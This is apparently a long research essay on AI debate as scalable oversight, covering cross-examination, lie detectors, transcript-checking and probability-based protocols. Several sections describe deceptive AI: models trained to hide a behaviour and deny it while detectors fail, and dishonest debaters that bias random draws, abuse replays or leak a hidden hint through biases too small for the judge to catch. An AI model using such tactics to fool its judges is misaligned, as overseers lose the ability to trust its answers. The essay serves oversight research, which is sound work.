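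The classifier, trained on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, achieved an AUROC above 99% on unfamiliar topics. Its AUROC was 76% on role-plays in which lying served a goal, such as a salesperson hiding a dog breed's health problems. It was only 42% when the model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, but using answer probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers raised it to 74%.

Newer research suggests that such methods fail when a model has learned to lie during training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at UK AISI. One was a classifier similar to Pacchiardi's, two used the model's internal activity, and the fourth used another model to read the chain of reasoning. Across 31 open models instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones.

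The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, so guessing scores 50%. The three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning scored between 50% and 65% on these versions, down from between 81% and 85% on the original models when those were instructed to lie. Reading the reasoning worked best, at 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. A judge who sees only public answers couldn't read that reasoning.

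One of the trained models shows how an examiner might still find a contradiction. It had learned to treat every user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. It gave this denial when asked directly, but used the feminine form *allée* when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a translator has to choose some form, but consistent use of the feminine across many such sentences would be hard to explain unless the model was treating the user as a woman. An examiner may therefore learn more from a task that depends on the hidden belief than from asking about it repeatedly.

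Some research suggests that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. When they resampled answers or reworded the dilemma, deceptive choices changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

At least for repeated sampling, this difference could simply reflect how rare deceptive choices were. Suppose a model chooses the deceptive option 20% of the time in every dilemma. When sampled again, it will switch from a deceptive choice to an honest one 80% of the time, but from an honest choice to a deceptive one only 20% of the time. Deceptive choices will appear four times less stable even though every choice comes from the same distribution. The researchers also found deceptive choices less stable when they added random noise to the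 model's internal activity, which gives their explanation some independent support. But a dishonest debater has instructions to defend a false answer, so its false answers should be more common and its occasional honest answers less stable.

There is also no general reason to expect lying to leave a trace in a model's answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that interrogation works on people partly because lying tends to stress them. As a difficult case, it describes a hypothetical model that only looks up stored responses. Such a model could store consistent false answers to every question an examiner might ask.

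### What a judge may infer

The table shows what can lead to each combination of consistency and truth, and what a judge may conclude.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The copies agree** | The debater may know the answer. The judge may hold it to its position but shouldn't treat agreement as proof. | The debater may have a misconception or a well-prepared lie. The judge may hold it to its position, but the opponent still has to show the error. |
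| **The copies contradict each other** | The debater may be unsure, have made a slip or have got a detail wrong. The judge may reject at least one answer, but not necessarily the claim. | The debater may be guessing or changing what its words mean. The judge may reject any argument that needs both answers to be true. |

The judge can see which row applies but not which column. How useful the row is depends on how often true and false claims survive questioning. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's examiner rejected about 81% of false claims and 4% of true ones. If half of all claims were false, as when two debaters defend opposite answers, 95% of the claims the examiner rejected would be false, as would 17% of those it accepted.

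Those rates come from a model that had no reason to prepare for questions. Most of the other models in these experiments were also not trained to win against an examiner. Even Cooney and colleagues trained their models only to hide a particular behaviour, not to beat the detectors. Training debaters to win could make false answers more consistent. If 90% of false claims survived questioning and the rate for true claims stayed the same, an accepted claim would be false 48% of the time, so the judge would learn almost nothing from a claim passing the examination. A rejected claim would be false only 70% of the time.

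These experiments use consistency to judge whether a claim is true, whereas Barnes and colleagues use it to establish what a debater means, which is what cross-examination was designed to do. A consistent falsehood is still useful for that purpose, as in the prime-counting debate, provided the honest debater can find the error.

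## Replacing repeated questions with a written record

If questioning is meant to establish what a debater means, the debater can write its position down once, and the judge can check the text. The text stays the same, whereas a copy of the model may answer differently each time it is asked. But the debater has to write down enough detail, and written sentences can still be ambiguous.

### Checking one step of a transcript

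Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper describes the purest form of this repair, for yes-or-no questions that a fixed procedure can settle in $T$ steps. Some steps may consult an oracle, which stands for human judgement. In this version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. Both debaters and the judge know the procedure before the debate begins. Debater A claims that the procedure returns "yes", and debater B disputes this.

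1. A writes out a transcript, which gives the result of every step in order. The last entry is the answer.
2. B names one step that A supposedly got wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and carries out that one step, asking the oracle if necessary. If A's result is correct, A wins the debate. If it isn't, B wins.

To count the primes up to 20, for example, the procedure might take the numbers one at a time, record whether each is prime and keep a running total. A debater who wants to reach nine must enter a false line, such as one that marks 9 as prime and raises the total from four to five. B points to that line. The judge reads it together with the previous total and notices that 9 is 3 × 3. The phrase "between 5 and 10" never comes up, because each line is about a single number.

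The honest side always wins. If the correct answer is "yes", an honest A writes the true transcript, and whichever step B names will pass. If the correct answer is "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an entry that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. An honest B runs the procedure itself, compares the results and names that entry.

Theorem 5.3 in the paper gives the costs. If each query to the oracle has length $l$, they are

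$$\underbrace{O(T\log T)}_{\text{each debater's time}}\qquad \underbrace{O(l\log T)}_{\text{judge's time}}\qquad \underbrace{O(1)}_{\text{judge's oracle queries}}$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means that the amount of work grows no faster than the expression inside the brackets, up to a constant factor. The logarithm appears because it takes $\log_2 T$ bits to specify an entry's position in a transcript of $T$ steps, which is about 10 bits for a thousand steps and 20 for a million. By these formulas, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the debaters' work by about 2,000 but only doubles the judge's, and the judge still needs at most one human judgement.

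Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind documents such as contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying experts to read every draft would be too expensive. Under the protocol, an expert would read only the disputed passage and whatever it depends on.

They call this a debate with cross-examination because their definition also covers reading selected parts of the transcript. As in the circuit debate from 2026, nobody questions a copy.

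Selective reading saves the judge a lot of work. In the paper's protocol without selective reading, the debaters use the halving method, and the judge checks a snapshot of the procedure's entire memory for each halving. For a procedure with a million steps and ten pages of memory, the judge has to check about 20 snapshots, or 200 pages.

### What the transcript demands

A stored transcript removes disagreement between calls because nobody calls A's model again after it finishes writing. Rereading a line of the transcript ten times therefore adds no risk of error, whereas asking an honest debater's copies ten questions gives them ten chances to make one.

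The model's writing is still random, however. Under the protocol, a single wrong step loses the debate even if the final answer is right. If a model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of writing a thousand steps without a mistake. To raise that to 95%, it would need an error rate of about one in 20,000 steps. But the debater can proofread its text before submitting it, unlike a copy under questioning.

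Random variation in the opponent, B, does less harm. If B finds a planted error in 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts will find it at least once 97% of the time. B can make these attempts privately and submit only an accusation that passes B's own check. Repeated attempts don't endanger an honest A as long as the judge reliably rejects false accusations, but they don't help if B has the same misconception as A.

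The guarantee also depends on both sides knowing the procedure in advance. A has to follow steps that B can also carry out, which rules out arguments that neither side could check, like the one about RSA-2048. In a variant of the protocol for problems where a debater proposes its own solution, such as a plan, A first writes down the solution and then the transcript of an agreed procedure for checking it.

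Many conclusions don't come with a transcript that a person could check. A chess program could write out every multiplication behind its rating of a position, and a judge could confirm any one of them without learning why the position is winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may carry out computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of manageable length, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Cross-examination in the 2019 form was meant to handle arguments too large to write down, so replacing it with a transcript means giving up on those arguments.

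Writing a claim down also fixes its wording, but the claim can still be ambiguous. The entries in the proof are bits, which have only one reading, whereas a prose entry could be "there are two primes between 5 and 10", which is true only if "between" includes 5. B also has to list what the disputed step depends on. In the formal version, the procedure determines that list. In prose, a dishonest B could leave out the line where A defined "between", so an honest A must be allowed to add it. If no such line exists, someone has to ask A what it meant, and A could again give inconsistent answers.

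The deterministic oracle is another idealisation, since two people can judge the same step differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a separate protocol for this case, in which debaters state probabilities.

### Shared notes

A less demanding fix is to keep the copies but give each one the debater's notes on what it meant. In the untested 2019 game with partners, the opponent could also read these notes, so it could look up a definition and go straight to the part of the argument that was false under that definition.

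With language models, the experimenter would store the notes alongside each statement and add them to the context of every copy. If a model takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone 60% of the time and the ice with its air 40% of the time, two copies without notes disagree in 48% of cases. With a note that defines the term, they should almost always agree.

Notes can also keep an honest debater's copies to one solution in the colouring problem. For a map with fifty regions, the notes can list the colour of each one. If the map has a billion regions, that list would be too long. The notes could instead give a rule for choosing a colouring, but that is useless to a copy that can't compute the result.

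A dishonest examiner can look for something the notes don't cover, however complete they are. The notes may also differ from what the model is doing if the model has a separate scratchpad that its opponent can't see.

### Replaying the debate after a surprise

The OpenAI team's other substitute for copies, good-faith backtracking, adds to the record only when an answer is unexpected. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater might expect its opponent to say that the upper group excludes 5, and plan to object that the group contains only one prime. If the opponent instead says that 5 is included, the debaters return to the round in which the claim appeared. The opponent confirms that 5 is included, and the debate continues from that round. The honest debater can now object that the argument counts 5 twice.

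When a debate ends without another surprise, each side has been able to predict the other's answer to every question it wanted to use. The team considers this equivalent to making both sides commit to those answers. It is also far less work than writing down every possible claim in advance, the idea Barnes abandoned. Twenty terms with two readings each can be combined in more than a million ways, but a particular debate may depend on only two or three of the terms.

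Backtracking is unusually lenient towards mistakes. An honest debater who misspeaks can correct its answer when asked to confirm it, and loses only time. A dishonest debater can also change its position without losing the debate, but must keep to one position from then on.

The team accepted that backtracking relied on good faith because it was only a way to run the experiment with people. With language models trained to win, replays would be worth abusing because everything after the return point is sampled again. A dishonest debater that wins 20% of debates and can force up to three replays, stopping as soon as it wins, would win 59% of the time. A version for models would need a strict limit on replays or a rule that other copies confirm the answer was surprising.

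### What debates between language models have tested

Experiments with language-model debaters have used a simpler written record, the transcript of the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), pairs of models argued for three rounds about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. In one version, the judge could ask questions after each round. The questions went into the shared transcript, which the debaters saw before answering.

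Nobody questions the debaters in the other experiments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images. They left out the judge's questions because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on two-round debates about stories from the collection Khan and colleagues used. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used 100 school mathematics problems and gave some debaters a calculator.

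| Experiment | Questions during the debate | Sampling of speeches | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | From the judge to the live debaters, in one version | Best of 16 drafts | Model judge 76% accurate (48% without debaters), human judges 88% (60%) |
| Kenton and colleagues | None | Best of 4 drafts, otherwise default settings | More accurate than with a single adviser on all tasks |
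| Arnesen and colleagues | None | Two speeches per turn when collecting training data | 77% accurate, with a gain of 4 percentage points from debate training |
| Sudhir and colleagues | None | Not stated | Score difference of 1.37 to 1.42 (1.24 without debaters) |

The score difference in the last row measures how much better a debater does when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, on a scale from −2 to 2. For debates in which both sides speak at the same time, the difference corresponds to an average probability of about 85% that the judge gives the right answer, compared with 81% for a judge who heard no arguments.

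None of these protocols sends a question to a separate copy of a debater, so the results are evidence about debate with a shared transcript and almost no evidence about cross-examination. The models are also old by now. The evidence for debate itself is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found clear gains over a judge working alone mainly where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage, and made the judge less accurate when judge and debaters were the same model.

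Letting the judge ask questions did not help in two experiments. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were equally accurate with and without being able to ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues also tested a single model arguing for an assigned answer. Its score difference was 1.23 when the judge only read its argument and between 0.28 and 0.37 when the judge could question it. They suggest that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate.

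That drop may have another cause, however, because the model under questioning had a different prompt, which told it that its arguments didn't have to be correct. Both experiments also had a weak judge question a live speaker, whereas in cross-examination an opponent as capable as the speaker questions a copy that doesn't know how the debate has developed.

In the reading tasks, the most important written record was the story. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They note that without this tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in their model's speeches.

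Debaters can still dispute what a verified quotation means. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the debaters disagreed about why a family was travelling through space. One quoted a character's plan to have many babies as proof that the family were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets. The other quoted the grandfather's remark about making a hundred million dollars as proof that they travelled for money. Each accused the other of misreading its quotation, and the tool couldn't determine who was right.

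Adding frozen copies to such experiments would take little engineering. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, the prompt for each round contained the rules, the assigned answer and the transcript so far, so an experimenter could restore a debater from round two by rebuilding that prompt. The debaters also wrote private reasoning in a scratchpad. If the prompt left out earlier scratchpads, as this description suggests, even the live debater had to work out again in round three what its round-two statements meant.

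Each time it was the model's turn in a debate, Arnesen and colleagues generated two speeches from the same context and continued the debate from both. They used the judge's verdicts on the resulting debates to teach the model which speech was better. Comparing the speeches in each pair could also show how often a debater gives one of its terms two different meanings.

### When the live debater speaks from its best draft

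Khan and Kenton's teams used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ drafts of a speech and a selector picks the most persuasive one. This would cause a problem for anyone who questions copies of the debater, because a copy that answers from a single draft follows a different policy from the live debater, even if its weights and context are identical.

Suppose each draft uses a particular reading of a term with probability $p$, and the selector prefers that reading whenever a draft offers it. The live debater then uses it with probability

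$$P_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of the reading in one draft | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.99% |

This can happen to an honest debater that has made no mistake and hasn't changed its position under pressure. Its argument might be correct whether or not "the iceberg" includes the air, and 20% of its drafts might define the term as the ice alone. If that definition makes the argument shorter and more persuasive, the best of 16 drafts will almost always use it. Copies that answer from a single draft will then contradict the live debater 80% of the time, and seven conflicts in 20 answers are enough to fail the test.

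Putting the copies' answers through the same selection would make the policies match, but 20 copies would require 320 drafts. The selector would also have to be frozen, because with access to the later rounds it would pick whichever answer had since become convenient, defeating the purpose of restoring an earlier copy. Selection also hides indecision. In the iceberg example, two copies disagree 32% of the time when each gives its first draft, but only about 5% of the time when each gives the best of 16. This would help a dishonest debater that wavers between two meanings as much as an honest one.

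Experimenters could instead give up best-of-N sampling for the live debater. Kenton and colleagues found that using one draft instead of four didn't substantially reduce the judge's accuracy, although four drafts did make the debater more persuasive. Accuracy might fall more in Khan and colleagues' setting, where more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

If the debate protocol still selects each speech from 16 drafts, it should also save the 15 rejected ones. They come from the same model in the same context, so they show how it might have used a disputed term before anyone challenged that term. An examiner could compare the drafts without any further calls to the model, but would still need copies of the model for questions the drafts don't address.

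## Protocols in which debaters state probabilities

A judge can settle a debate from its transcript only if every step has one correct result. When a step requires human judgement, people may reasonably disagree, and only three in four might agree with a debater that writes "yes". One proposed fix is for the debater to report that share as a probability. The judge then checks the probability, so it no longer matters that a single answer could have been different.

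### A debate that draws its answers at random

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate such a protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The two debaters start from a written plan that tells them to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the oracle may answer differently each time. The correct overall answer is "yes" if the plan would return "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it would return "yes" less than one third of the time.

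Debater A claims that the answer is "yes", and debater B disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time.

1. A states the probability that the next result is "yes", given the earlier results that this step depends on. For one study, A might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, which it is supposed to choose at random. The copies can't communicate. The software adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, which mathematicians call addition modulo 1. For example, 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.2.
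3. If the result is no larger than A's probability, the step counts as "yes". Since 0.2 is below 0.75, the debaters record the study as flawed and leave it out.
4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it by objecting to A's probability.

If B never objects, the last recorded result decides the debate. If B objects, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say "yes" with A's number. A wins if the two are close enough; otherwise B wins.

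In a second run of the same debate, the draw might keep the study in. The two runs would still be consistent if A said 75% both times. The copies are used here to prevent either debater from choosing the outcome of a step, not to compare answers as they usually are. If one copy picks its number uniformly at random and the other picks without seeing it, the sum modulo 1 is also uniformly random, however the second copy picks.

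### How far small errors carry

Even a careful debater's probabilities will be slightly off, and small errors can add up. Suppose a plan involves 100 independent human judgements and returns "yes" only if all of them are "yes". If the chance of each person saying "yes" falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of the plan returning "yes" falls from 100% to 37%.

The protocol therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the plan is. A plan $M$ is K-Lipschitz at the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for any other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

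$$\sup_x \bigl|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\bigr| \;<\; K\,\sup_z \bigl|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is the question under debate, $z$ is any query to the oracle, 1 stands for "yes", and "sup" means the largest value the expression can approach. In words, if no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K$ points.

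$K$ is about 1 for a plan that asks one person one question and returns the reply, and about 100 for the plan that needs 100 unanimous judgements. Majority votes lie in between. If 101 people vote and each says "yes" 90% of the time, $K$ is only about 2, because it would take a large change in opinion to overturn the result. If opinion is almost evenly split, $K$ is about 8.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest A with a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time, whatever B does (completeness 3/5). If the claim is false and B is honest, A wins at most two fifths of the time (soundness 2/5). Most of the possible error comes from the plan, which may return the wrong answer almost a third of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the error, and with 101 debates the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

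The proof works because B doesn't need to catch every error. For $K=1$, B objects when its own estimate differs from A's by at least a third of a percentage point. If A is off by at least half a point, B almost certainly objects and almost certainly wins. If A is off by less than a quarter of a point, B almost never objects, but errors this small can shift the final result by at most about 0.67 points. For errors between these limits, B may or may not object, and the proof holds either way.

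### Twenty million judgements

The price of this precision falls on the judge. The protocol sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$. After an objection, the judge collects

$$r = 192\,d^2\ln 100$$

human answers, and A loses if its number differs from their average by $1/(4d)$ or more.

| $K$ | $d$ | Judge's tolerance (percentage points) | Human answers for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 | 20 million |
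| 2 | 300 | 0.08 | 80 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.02 | 2 billion |

For $K=1$, the tolerance is 1/600. A debater that stated a probability of 75% wins only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of about 20 million answers are "yes".

The protocol's main achievement is that the number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the plan. But someone who carried out the plan without the protocol would need at most one judgement per step. With these constants and $K=1$, if B objects, the protocol saves human effort only on plans that involve more than 20 million judgements.

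For sensitive plans, the protocol may never save anything. The number of answers grows with $K^2$, so there is a saving only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. A close majority vote among $T$ people has a $K$ of about $0.8\sqrt{T}$, which makes $K^2$ proportional to $T$ and cancels the saving.

Better constants would reduce the number of answers needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust that version. A sharper bound on sampling error, of the kind that Holland and colleagues use, would reduce the 20 million to about 3.3 million. Also accepting guarantees of 58% and 46% instead of 60% and 40% would allow a tolerance ten times as wide and reduce the number to about 33,000, which is still many people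 to ask about a flaw in one study. Whatever the constants, measuring a proportion ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many answers.

### The honest debater's own noise

The randomness in this protocol comes from the oracle. People may disagree about the study, but an honest debater has to report very nearly the right share, so it gives nearly the same number every time. In the proof for $K=1$, the honest A comes within 0.08 percentage points of the truth at each step, with almost no failures over the whole debate.

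The honest A does this by simulating human answers and counting them. A plan with 1,000 steps requires about 50 million simulated answers per step, or 50 billion in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a capable model knows human judgement well enough to simulate these answers, and leave open whether approximate knowledge would be enough.

A language model could run many copies of itself and count their answers, but the proportions would converge on the model's own answer distribution rather than on people's. If its copies call the study flawed 80% of the time and people do so 75% of the time, more sampling would bring the estimate closer to 80%, not 75%.

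A debater could also write down a probability directly, but that number may vary from call to call. If its reports are right on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 97% of them would fail the judge's test at $K=1$. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, rewording a question sometimes moved GPT-4's forecast by more than a hundred times the judge's tolerance, though GPT-4 is an old model. The protocol requires extremely consistent probabilities instead of consistent verdicts.

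### Language models as a source of random numbers

The protocol also requires an honest debater's copy to choose a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Deterministic inference, which keeps a debater's answers consistent, would make this number predictable. Ordinary sampling draws the number from the model's answer distribution, and there is no particular reason to expect training on text prediction to make that distribution uniform.

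A debater can exploit an uneven distribution in its opponent's numbers. Suppose an honest B's copies say 0.7 half the time and choose uniformly otherwise. A dishonest A correctly reports a probability of 50% for some step but wants the result to be "yes", so it has its own copy say 0.5. Whenever B's copy says 0.7, the sum modulo 1 is 0.2 and the step counts as "yes". The step then comes out "yes" 75% of the time instead of 50%, and B can't object because A's probability was correct. A debater with the same weights as its opponent could easily discover this habit by questioning copies of itself.

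The proof allows a distortion of only about 0.67 points per step at $K=1$, and this one is 25 points. It is easy to fix, because ordinary software can supply the random numbers, and the Lean version already takes them from outside the debate. With that change, the printed protocol no longer includes any questions to copies, and the judge's freedom to read only the disputed step is the only part of cross-examination left.

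### Biases too small to catch

A debater can also use the judge's tolerance for purposes unrelated to winning. In an example from Holland and colleagues, A debates whether a bridge is unsafe and also wants to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. At each step, A estimates the probability honestly, then adds a small amount $\Delta$ if the hint is true or subtracts $\Delta$ if the hint is false.

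If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, which is 0.04 percentage points for $K=1$, an honest B has almost no chance of a successful objection, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the plan's own chance of returning "yes". Over $T$ rounds, the information that the recorded results give about the hint grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until they have revealed most of what there is to learn. (The paper's discussion gives $\Delta T$, but its theorem and proof give $\Delta^2T$.) The square appears for the same reason that it takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that does so 49% of the time.

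At the largest bias covered by this result, $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, so the strict tolerance makes the leak through the hidden channel very slow. Widening the tolerance reduces the judge's work but speeds up the leak. If the tolerance were ten times wider, the judge would do a hundredth of the work, but the leak would take only about 58,000 rounds.

An objection from B can make this problem worse by showing the judge A's exact number, which can reveal the hint completely. A's honest estimate is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of samples, so it can take only certain values. Adding or subtracting $\Delta$ usually moves it to a value that an honest count could never produce.

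Questioning more copies of A would not expose the bias, because each report on its own is accurate enough to pass. Holland and colleagues propose the window test described earlier, which detects a steady bias of at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ over a window of $W$ rounds. Detecting a bias of $1/(16d)$ therefore requires a window of at least 256 rounds. The judge must collect human answers for every round in the window, about 11 billion answers for $K=1$. These results are purely mathematical and don't show whether a language model would learn to hide information this way.

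### Giving odds on an argument nobody can check

In the stochastic protocol, A must still go through every step of the plan. Debates that break a claim into smaller claims and follow only one of them are much shorter, but they let a dishonest debater hide an error where neither side can find it, as in the claims about the factors of RSA-2048. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to deal with this problem. In its protocol, a prover makes the claim and breaks it into parts, and an estimator only states how likely each one is to be true.

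The debate begins with the estimator's probability for the main claim. Each round then works as follows.

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result lies on the side it predicted, and loses if it doesn't.
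5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

On average, a prover that predicts the right direction gains the difference between the estimator's old and new probabilities, multiplied by the stake for that round. Suppose the estimator first gives a piece of software a 30% chance of working. The prover calls this too low and presents a set of tests. If the estimator's probabilities for those tests now imply an 80% chance, the prover gains half the stake on average. In the last round, which has the highest stake, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

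An estimator can therefore do well without finding the error. Suppose a prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. The estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance of being that one, without identifying the false claim. The prover can't tell which range contains the factor either, so it will probably continue with an empty one, where the estimator is off by only ten points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimator will be off by one point, so the prover can't gain much from its false claim.

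The formal guarantee concerns average payoffs. If the argument meets a stability condition with parameter $\rho$ and the debate has $m$ rounds, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim expects a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,m+1}}$$

For any prover, some estimator also limits the prover's average payoff to about this amount multiplied by how often the prover's answers are correct. The prover therefore gets the highest average payoff by answering correctly. This protocol is a way of rewarding models during training over many questions. Unlike the stochastic protocol, it doesn't give a reliable verdict on a single question.

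### Which arguments are stable

An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most $\varepsilon$ change the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims to be true. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong, each is wrong 20% of the time but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho$ is 5. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the five, and all five are true, three have to fail together to overturn it. If those three are chosen at random, each subclaim fails 60% of the time, so $\rho$ is $5/3$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, where $\rho$ is 4.

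Over five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about 1/21 when a majority of subclaims is enough and 1/15,625 when every subclaim has to hold. The second payoff would be very hard to detect in the ordinary noise of training.

A prover loses if it knows the right answer but can support it only with an unstable argument. The estimator can put a little doubt on each of many subclaims, and the protocol cannot distinguish the true argument from a false one with a hidden error. The paper counts this as erring on the side of safety, since the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds even without stability. It suggests that a proof checker such as Lean could handle mathematical claims, which tend to depend on every step.

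Arguments from many pieces of evidence suit the protocol better, but computation also limits how many subclaims they can use. The estimator has to give a probability to each of the $2^q$ combinations of $q$ subclaims, and the computation it needs in the proof contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, which is about 160,000 for five subclaims and about $2\times10^{19}$ for twenty. A prover with twenty studies would have to group them into a few subclaims and spread them over several rounds.

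The July 2026 revision changed the stability condition to correct an error in the main theorem, which came from defining stability through conditional probabilities. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* raised a related worry about an earlier version, which obtained stability by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, though the post's author had not had the argument checked. The new definition doesn't assume independence, because it has to hold for every way errors in the subclaims could occur together.

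### Does the estimator need to question the prover?

The theory depends on the prover having a fixed strategy, even though nobody in this protocol asks the prover the same question several times and compares the answers.

The estimator in the proof is a program that repeatedly queries the prover's strategy to find how the prover would react to different probabilities. It can be built only after that strategy is fixed, so in the theory the prover commits first and the estimator responds. The construction also uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but training would have to find it. To help training do so, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

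The theorem also treats the prover as a function that always returns the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its answers fits this description only if the software fixes its random draws or treats them as part of the input.

The last round does contain a question to something like a frozen copy. The software asks the prover for the evidence that the final claim depends on, without showing it the rest of the debate. This stops the prover from adapting the evidence to how the debate has gone, so that all its answers belong to a single underlying proof. As in the colouring problem, an honest language model could work out a different valid solution on each call, and so lose the round with the highest stake without having made a mistake.

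### Training an estimator

The 2025 paper suggests that an estimator produce probabilities either by sampling a model's answer many times or by reading the probability that the model gives to the token for its answer. With 100 samples, the standard error is up to five percentage points. The token probability avoids this sampling noise but can still change with the wording of the claim. Neither method ensures that the probabilities are calibrated, so claims given a 70% chance may not be true about 70% of the time.

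In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models as both prover and estimator, starting with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The debates used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They trained the estimator on every batch of debates and the prover on every fifth batch.

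They scored the estimator with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The scores fluctuated throughout training without consistently improving, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Training larger versions with three and eight billion parameters produced the same pattern. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% at every level, even though its prompt included the passage. The prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

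Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically lead to behaviour that models can learn, and they regard the problem as structural rather than merely a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that the problem is structural because, as they acknowledge, it was limited by model size and computing power. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. Without training, the smallest model sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

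The estimator's task also differed from the one in the theory. Guan and Hou trained it directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims, whereas the theory uses human judgement only in the last round and otherwise rewards the estimator for giving probabilities the prover can't exploit. An estimator could meet that standard even if its probabilities were poorly calibrated, as long as the prover couldn't detect the errors. The results are therefore evidence that small models do poorly at assigning useful probabilities to claims in ordinary language, but they are weak evidence about how a current frontier model would do.

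## Training debaters to answer consistently

Developers could try to train their debaters to answer consistently. But cross-examination is meant to be part of a game that models train on, and it doesn't simply reward consistency.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

A debater benefits when its copies agree with it, because the opponent can quote any contradiction against it. It also benefits when the opponent can't predict the copies' answers, because the opponent may then prepare the wrong attack. But the opponent may be a copy of the same model, so Barnes and colleagues worried that a debater has to be unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They thought this might make training unstable and suspected that the game has no equilibrium.

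They illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. A team loses unless both members play the same move, and teammates can't coordinate without the other team knowing.

A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a team always plays rock, its members' moves always match, but the other team can play paper and win every time. If each member picks a move at random, their moves differ two thirds of the time. An opposing team that always plays rock then wins seven games in nine and loses one.

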